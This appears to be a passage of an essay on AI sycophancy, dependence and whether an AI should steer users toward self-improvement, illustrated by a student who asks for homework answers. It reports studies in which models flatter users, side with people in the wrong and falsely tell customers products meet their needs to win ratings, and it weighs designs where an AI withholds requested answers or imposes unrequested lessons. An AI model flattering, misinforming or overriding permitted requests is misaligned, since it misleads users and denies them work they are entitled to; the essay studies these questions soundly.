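Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI flatters people and how that flattery affects them. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The tests included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent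 of the time.

In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to get either a flattering reply or a critical one. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum, while 800 others discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI.

| Flattering reply compared with critical reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
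| Belief that one was in the right | 43 to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 21 to 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

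Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy flattery because it confirms their good opinion of themselves without requiring them to change. People may also fail to recognise it as flattery, since participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

Each participant in these experiments saw only one kind of reply, so the results don't show whether people would choose flattery over criticism if offered both. The experiments also compared flattery only with disapproval, and people might have liked a tactful reply that took neither side. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was at fault, so some of the participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

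The effect matters for CEV as well as for chatbots. If people rarely wish to be morally better because they don't see their own faults, an AI trained on approval would help hide those faults from them. If a designer then asked people whether they wanted to be kinder or fairer, their answers would partly reflect what the AI had been telling them.

### Help that people rate highly and then regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic. The team used AI to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They searched for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The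 most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Among conversations that users had rated, the researchers found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that people had already acted against their values. In about 50 cases, for example, people sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it, some saying "It wasn't me."

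People may change their minds between receiving help and living with the result, but this comparison is weaker evidence of that than it appears. The researchers often used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, and people who regret something naturally rate it badly. The ratings also came from different conversations, so they do not show the same person changing her rating.

People who had come to believe something false, however, gave more thumbs-up than average, and most showed continued belief rather than regret. So regret can reveal a mistake only if the person discovers it.

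Sharma and colleagues had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, then used a standard preference model to pick the best one. The model had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the average reply, so it did not favour such replies, as users apparently do, but it did not steer Claude away from them either.

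Most of this concerns relationships, health and personal decisions. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on her values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Ana's copied homework might therefore not count as disempowerment, however much she wanted to learn.

### Asking again later

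If people change their minds after they see the results of advice, developers could wait until then to ask for a rating. But that is slow, and people would suffer the consequences of bad advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences instead. They trained small chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger AI played the customer, made a choice after the conversation, saw a simulated outcome and then rated the advice.

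When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, their satisfaction scores rose during training while the customers' results got worse. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the sets had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did. Training on later ratings improved the customers' results across the tests, and Liang and colleagues report that it also did so in a study with human participants.

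The simulated outcome does not have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. The chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too hopeful about a television, but it can't raise a later rating this way because the simulation of what happens after the purchase doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the television.

But these customers resemble Fred, who wanted a diamond and asked for the wrong box. Each had a fixed requirement, and the outcome showed whether the product met it. Ana, by contrast, may know exactly what copying will do to her and still be torn. The course-advising task also tested how well the AI helped someone choose a course, not whether that person then did the work.

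Real people do revise their ratings of chatbot conversations. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a conversation when it ends, and asks again if they later do something related, such as booking a trip they had discussed. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most. When trust changed, it usually fell, often because people had checked the answer elsewhere.

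That trial was tiny, and the researchers used BITE only to collect ratings, not to train an AI. They also leave open which of the two ratings is correct. But BITE already covers homework, so a larger study could ask students to rate a copied solution on the night they use it and again after the exam. Waiting until after the exam would matter because the Turkish pupils who had used a plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less.

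Later ratings are also biased, because people give them after the effort is over. Leo was right to refuse a lesson that would take 6 units of effort and bring him 5 units of benefit. If he had taken it anyway, he might rate it highly after the exam, when he has the benefit and has half forgotten the work. An AI trained only on ratings like his would learn to recommend lessons that aren't worth the effort.

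The AI could reduce this problem by asking at several points. Before the lesson, Ana and Mia would say yes and Leo would say no. Straight afterwards, Mia would say it had been far harder than she expected, and Ana would say it was about as hard as she expected. After the exam, the AI could ask whether the lesson had been worth the effort, and only Ana would say yes.

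## Should an AI help people improve when they have not asked?

Late on Thursday, Ana pastes an exercise into an AI system and asks for the solution. On Monday she said she would rather learn to do it herself, and on Tuesday she started the exercises and gave up. This is some evidence that she would still rather learn, but it may be misleading, and a designer has to decide what the AI should do with it.

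### Four designs

An AI that fulfils requests gives Ana the solution. A second design asks whether she wants the answer or help finding it, then does as she says. A third starts teaching by showing her a hint, with a button that reveals the full solution at any time. A fourth predicts what she would want if she were informed and had time to think, and acts on that prediction even if she disagrees.

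Suppose Ana wants only the finished homework, because the course is a formality and she would rather paint. The request-fulfilling AI gives her exactly what she wants. Answering the question takes her a few seconds, and getting past the hint takes a click, although both will annoy her if the AI forgets her reply and starts again every evening. The predictive AI also gives her the solution if it predicts her wishes correctly, but otherwise she has to sit through a lesson she doesn't want.

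If she wants to learn but has present bias, the request-fulfilling AI lets her down. Asking her on Thursday night may not help much, so it would be better to ask her on Monday what she wants to do on Thursday. Starting with a hint may get her started, but the chess players pressed their help button more and more often. Many learners will therefore take an easy way out if they have one, and only the predictive AI can keep her working on the lesson.

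In an invented example, 100 people send the same request, of whom 40 want to learn and 60 want only the finished work. A lesson takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit to a learner but none to the others. Compared with just getting the answer, it leaves a learner 4 units better off and anyone else 6 units worse off. If the AI asks whether they want a lesson, replying takes 0.2 units of effort, and 10 of the 40 learners choose the lesson. If it starts teaching without asking, leaving the lesson takes 0.5 units, and 20 of the learners stay.

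| Design | Learners who take the lesson | Others who have to take it | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfil the request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Teach first, with a way out | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Predict, right 80% of the time | 32 | 12 | 56 |
| Predict, right 70% of the time | 28 | 18 | 4 |

The predictive AI does best if it is accurate, but its advantage disappears quickly as it makes more mistakes. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, adding a button that lets people exit its lessons would reduce the total from 56 to 50, because some learners would leave. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, the button would raise the total from 4 to 40. A designer who isn't sure how well the AI predicts people should therefore include the button.

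The ranking also depends on how many people want to learn. If only 10 of the 100 did, handing over the answers would do better than asking everyone, teaching everyone first or imposing lessons. A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the fourth row, 12 people lose an evening to a lesson they neither asked for nor wanted, and the gains to 32 other people don't compensate them.

### What a friend may guess

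CEV is the most ambitious predictive design, yet Yudkowsky warned people against treating one another this way. He wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other too poorly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. In his view, if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer, and a politician who claims to be following someone's volition while that person protests should not be believed. He accepted exceptions, such as parents with their children.

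A friend who followed this rule could remind Ana of what she said on Monday and offer to go through the exercise with her. If she still asked for the answer, he would give it to her, since insisting would break the rule. The rule is less clear than it looks, because Ana might agree to a lesson at breakfast and refuse one at eleven at night.

Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence needed different precautions from a friend. Both of his reasons for the rule for friends might be weaker for a superintelligence, which could predict people far better than their friends can and might not share the human urge to meddle. But today's chatbots have only a few messages to go on, and their makers have commercial reasons to influence what people do, so the rule for friends seems to suit chatbots better.

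Yudkowsky also wanted CEV to accept a veto from people's distant future selves more readily than a command, which would need wider agreement. He wrote that the AI should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

An AI's refusal to do Ana's homework is hard to classify as a veto or a command. It looks like a veto because it rules out one thing and leaves her free to do anything else. But if the work is due at midnight, she has to take the lesson or fail, which makes the refusal more like a command. A warning that she may regret copying the solution is a much clearer case of the "no" Yudkowsky had in mind, and she can ignore it.

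Yudkowsky soon took this asymmetry out of the core of CEV because it could make large improvements too hard to agree on. He discussed a similar problem with the "Last Judge", a person who might approve or reject the outcome CEV predicted before the AI acted. He imagined someone from 1800 judging the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. People who can veto their own improvement may reject changes they would later be ashamed to have opposed.

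That is a serious objection to letting people's present selves make the final decision about humanity's future, but a weak one to letting Ana choose with a button, because if she rejects tonight's lesson by mistake, she can take it tomorrow.

### The designer's idea of a better self

People who build AI tutors have usually done well at school, and many like learning. When they try to work out what Ana would want on reflection, they may just imagine her being more like them.

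Yudkowsky saw the same danger in CEV. When someone suggested giving the wisest people more influence, he replied that the AI could identify them only from people's own judgements of wisdom. Programmers who wrote in their own criteria, he said, would be "taking over the world by proxy". He compared extrapolation to climbing a mountain with no hook from the sky to lift anyone to the top, so it has to start from people as they are now.

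He tested his own plan by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to build their religious beliefs into it, so he concluded that he shouldn't build in his own moral principles either. A designer can apply a similar test to homework. Suppose a company believed that everyone's better self would pray, and its AI answered each request with a short scripture lesson and a button to skip it. A designer who would object to that default can't justify the statistics lesson just by saying that learning is good for people.

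One such reason is that Ana said she wanted to learn statistics. Another sign of honesty would be that the AI sometimes recommends less effort. A student still doing exercises at two in the morning before an exam might well wish, on reflection, that she had gone to bed. An AI that finds a hidden wish to study in everybody but never finds a hidden wish to rest is probably reflecting its makers' preferences.

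### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, raised several objections to CEV that also apply to smaller predictive designs. (SIAI was Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.) He pointed out that a prediction covers a range of possible futures, and a single volition may not fit them all. Ana might become a statistician in one future and a painter in another, and each future Ana might want something different from tonight. Yudkowsky had planned for this by having CEV leave options open, or even fail safely, when people's volitions did not converge. But Hibbard thought failure likely, and an AI that fails safely by doing nothing can't stop someone else from building a worse one.

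Hibbard also found Yudkowsky inconsistent about how an AI would recognise what people want. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of an AI that learns to make people smile, because it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yet he expected CEV to change its rules if people screamed. Hibbard asked why one system could read human emotions reliably and the other could not. The two cases differ somewhat, since an AI that only responds to screams has less reason to manufacture them than one rewarded for smiles. But Yudkowsky hadn't explained how the AI would recognise human emotions.

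Hibbard wanted the AI to keep interacting with people instead of computing their volition in advance. It would use a formula that combined everyone's happiness and gave extra weight to long-term happiness. He thought CEV assumed a final state of human history, whereas history has always been a process with room for further progress. This criticism is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky described CEV as a starting point that people could replace.

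The preference for continued interaction still suits an AI that helps with homework. Ana can take a few lessons to find out whether she likes statistics, and the AI can learn more from her responses than from any forecast. The risk is that the AI changes her while consulting her, since an AI that adjusted itself to people's happiness could easily end up flattering them. Hibbard's extra weight on the long term would help only if the AI could tell which pleasures last.

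### The case against nudging

An AI that starts with a hint is using a nudge. *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, popularised the term for anything that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding an option or greatly changing its cost. They argued that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgement. They also pointed out that nudging is hard to avoid, since a cafeteria has to put some dish at the front.

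This last argument is weaker in Ana's case. A customer who takes whatever is at the front may have no particular wish, but Ana has typed hers. The AI can follow her instruction, so its designer can't say that some nudge was inevitable.

Sugden, who defends people's opportunity to choose and does not look for preferences behind their choices, doubts that people want this kind of help as often as its supporters believe. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017), he argued that people can say they ought to live more healthily without asking anyone to steer them. He thinks economists should stop advising an imaginary benevolent planner and instead advise individuals, who can decide for themselves whether to accept an offer. A designer who took this view would make a study mode, tell Ana about it and leave it switched off.

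Sunstein replied in 2018 that people's own judgement settles some cases but not others. In the first group, people already know what they want, like drivers who use satellite navigation to get where they are going. In the second, people admit that they lack self-control, like a smoker whom a reminder may help. In the third, people have no settled preference beforehand or come to like whatever they were nudged towards, so their own judgement may not favour one design. Ana belongs in the second group if she keeps trying to study and is angry with herself for stopping. If she would be equally glad to have spent the term on statistics or the guitar, she belongs in the third, and the AI has little reason to steer her.

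The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a more practical objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). To correct people's mistakes, a planner must know what they really want, how strong each bias is, how the biases interact and what people already do to control themselves. Correcting one bias alone can make a choice worse.

Suppose Ana has a β of 0.5 and is offered a study session that takes 6 units of effort. She expects 10 units of benefit from it, but she is overoptimistic and would get only 5. Tonight the session seems worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so she refuses. That happens to be right, because its true value is −6 + 5 = −1. If an AI cured her present bias but not her overoptimism, the session would seem worth −6 + 10 = 4. She would study and end up 1 unit worse off.

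An AI tutor is in a better position than the lawmakers whom Rizzo and Whitman mainly had in mind. It can treat each person differently, ask questions and notice when a lesson goes badly, whereas a tax on sugar is the same for everyone who buys a biscuit. But it can also learn exactly which wording makes Ana give in.

Rizzo and Whitman also warn that mild paternalism tends to lead to stronger kinds. With software, each step could be very small. A company that finds most students pressing the button for the full solution might move the button into a menu, then make it appear only after a minute, then require students to attempt the exercise first. Together, these changes would turn a hint into a compulsory lesson.

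### How fulfilling requests can hurt people

Yudkowsky immediately followed his advice to respect a friend's refusal with an argument in the other direction. He imagined giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why a wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred tells it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between killing Fred with such a genie and shooting him. Whoever hands someone enormous power shares the blame for what follows, even if the person asked for it and heard a warning.

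Ana's wish to copy homework is not deadly, and she can stop copying next week. The argument is stronger when the harm is greater and harder to reverse, as with a permanent change to the brain. Such choices most need checking, but an AI's predictions about them are also the least reliable, because the change may alter what the person cares about. A useful compromise is for the AI to agree to a permanent change only after Ana has asked for it several times over some months. The AI could do this without claiming to know what she really wants.

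An offer can also do harm when nobody accepts it. In *Harmful Options*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky argued that an extra option can leave real people worse off, though a perfectly rational person could ignore it. Someone who chooses one dessert from fourteen may enjoy it less than if there had been two, because she thinks about everything she gave up. A video game with an easy route always in view would probably be less fun even for a player who never took it. He also imagined a devil who makes a man's life miserable by following him around with tempting offers.

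Part of his case relied on research suggesting that self-control uses up a limited store of mental energy, but when 23 laboratories tested this together in 2016, they found almost no effect. The example of the game is better supported, since many of the chess players said that pressing the help button made their games less rewarding. But these players did use the button, so their answers don't show that it would have spoiled the games of someone who left it alone.

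*Devil's Offers*, another of his 2008 posts, draws on John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which people have complete control over their own minds. Yudkowsky thought such a world dangerous because one moment of weakness in a lifetime could lead to permanent addiction or a botched edit of one's own brain. People would need constant, stern willpower, which might not be much fun. He doubted that a superintelligence was helping people by bringing them temptations they would never have met on their own.

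This is a large change from the Sysop he pictured in 2001. It also suggests a fifth design, in which the AI gives the finished answer only on request. A student could get the solution by typing a clear request, but would not see a button for it under every exercise. The teaching-first AI, which always shows a way out, would be rather like the video game with the easy route.

A student, though, already faces the temptation to get answers from an AI, and if one AI withholds them, she can open another. Withholding answers works best where a school or parent controls which tools are available, or where the learner has chosen the restriction.

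Children are the hardest case for a design based only on what people want. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn it into something quite unlike a human adult. He found that horrifying, although he admitted that a later civilisation might not. This was one reason he based CEV on humanity as a whole instead of each person separately. The other was that humanity could choose to switch from a collective system to an individual one, but might never be able to switch back.

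Most societies agree with him about children. They require a six-year-old to learn to read whether or not she feels like it, and let her make such choices when she is older. A tutor therefore needs much less justification for withholding answers from a 12-year-old in a maths lesson than from Ana, who is an adult. The Turkish pupils, who did worse after practising with a chatbot that gave them solutions, fall somewhere between these two cases.

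### What AI companies tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI to behave, says that Claude should avoid encouraging people to depend on it when this is not in their interest, but accepts reliance that they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her.

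A florist who wants a chart of her sales should simply get one. If Ana told Claude on Monday that she wanted to learn statistics, Claude has reason to offer her more than just the answer on Thursday. But the rule doesn't say how hard Claude should press her if she insists on just the answer, or what it should do if she has told only her sister about her goal. Anthropic also warns Claude against being paternalistic or moralising, which suggests that it should give way.

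OpenAI revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. The revised rules are organised around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version also explains how models should use memories and earlier conversations as evidence of what someone wants.

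*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec on whether a model should obey users or predict what they want. OpenAI rejects both extremes. It says a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, is least useful in situations people did not foresee, and a model that privately decides what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. OpenAI's examples are a user who might later regret sending an angry email, and one who might recognise that a harder choice serves their deeper commitments. The model may raise such points and help the user think, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

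For Ana, this means a reminder and an offer, then the answer if she still wants it. Yudkowsky's genie acts similarly when it warns Fred and then obeys him. OpenAI avoids the most serious part of Yudkowsky's objection by setting separate limits on harmful requests, but those limits still allow many foolish wishes.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complains that many of the new examples have several good reasons for the same answer, so they are little help in cases where the reasons conflict. The angry email illustrates this, since almost everyone would agree to pause for a moment before sending it, whereas an extra hour of statistics at midnight is a real burden. A more useful example would have been a student who has asked for lessons in the past, asks for the answer tonight and is annoyed at being reminded of the earlier request.

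Writing down a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. Anthropic says that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about its models and the new Spec. In addition, most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A school could set up a tutor that never gives answers, and another company could use the same model for a homework service that gives only answers.

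*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and others, tested something close to these rules. The researchers used other AI models to score AI assistants on six kinds of support for human agency, including whether they encouraged learning and whether they avoided manipulating people's values. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation. All the assistants tested are older than OpenAI's new Spec and Anthropic's current constitution.

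Researchers could easily test this more directly by sending a model the same exercise a thousand times and, in half the conversations, adding an earlier message in which the student says she wants to learn the method. A model that followed Anthropic's rule should offer to teach far more often in that half. The researchers could then have the student refuse the offer and count how many times the model repeats it.

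### Would free societies choose to improve?

Ana's problem also arises for whole societies. If advanced AI makes everyone rich and free, people could use their freedom to work out what is worth doing, or they could choose not to, just as many people turn down a free course.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that a future could be free, peaceful and rich and still miss most of the value it might have had. It might, for example, mistreat a huge number of digital minds, or fill distant galaxies with things of little worth. A society would have to get many separate questions right, and one serious moral mistake could lose much of the possible value. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are correct, people are unlikely to reach a good future unless they deliberately try to.

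*Convergence and Compromise* then considers how likely the best case is, in which most people come to hold the correct moral view and are motivated to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this unlikely. People agree on many things today partly because health, wealth and peace are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of all three. People who reflect from different starting points, or by different methods, may reach different conclusions. Some will not reflect at all, and others will learn what is right but not care enough to do it.

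The last two worries fit the evidence that few individuals put becoming more moral high among the changes they want in themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. If a few people care deeply about doing what is best, and most care about their own surroundings, both groups can gain by trading. Suppose one person in a hundred wants distant galaxies used well, and the other 99 care only about what happens near the Earth. The minority could give up its share of nearby resources in return for control of the distant ones, and people who want to use the universe well would then control most of it. But this works only if the groups want different things, and it could go badly wrong if people can profit by threatening to create what others hate most.

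Yudkowsky considered a darker version, in which only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice when an AI extrapolated their volitions. The other 80 per cent would be too selfish to vote for their own ruin, but they might approve a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since it would not harm the voters themselves. He called this a real possibility under CEV, but refused to rule it out in advance because programmers who adjusted the result until they liked it would be deciding for humanity.

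He was optimistic because kind wishes may add up while hateful ones cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, wanted compatible things. That may be true of hatred between groups, but not of indifference. If nearly everyone is content to ignore the suffering of some new kind of mind, their wishes don't conflict, so they won't cancel out.

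Other thinkers would give societies time to decide. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then think carefully about its future before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objected in 2021 that such a pause would need a world government strong enough to stop people from competing and expanding. He feared that the people running that government would grow comfortable and never end the pause. Another problem is that even if a society set aside a thousand years for moral philosophy, its citizens might prefer to spend the time on other things, just as people offered a free course may not take it.

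They might also ask an AI for the conclusions. Yudkowsky thought that a CEV should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He feared that if people got used to consulting their extrapolated volition, they would one day ask it a moral question and be told that the only method they knew for answering it was to consult their extrapolated volition. An AI that extrapolates our values from how we reason depends on our continuing to reason. Ana's homework raises the same problem on a much smaller scale, since a student who copies every solution eventually has no method of her own to improve.

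History gives some support to both sides. Yudkowsky noted how much moral ideas had improved over a few thousand years, and most people did not have to seek out self-improvement for that to happen. In Britain, for example, a fairly small group of campaigners against the slave trade wrote pamphlets, organised boycotts and petitioned Parliament until much of the public agreed with them. A free society may therefore need only a determined minority to reflect, as long as the rest can hear them and are willing to be persuaded. But the British public had to listen to their neighbours and read the same few newspapers, whereas people whose AI shows them only what they ask for might never come across such arguments.
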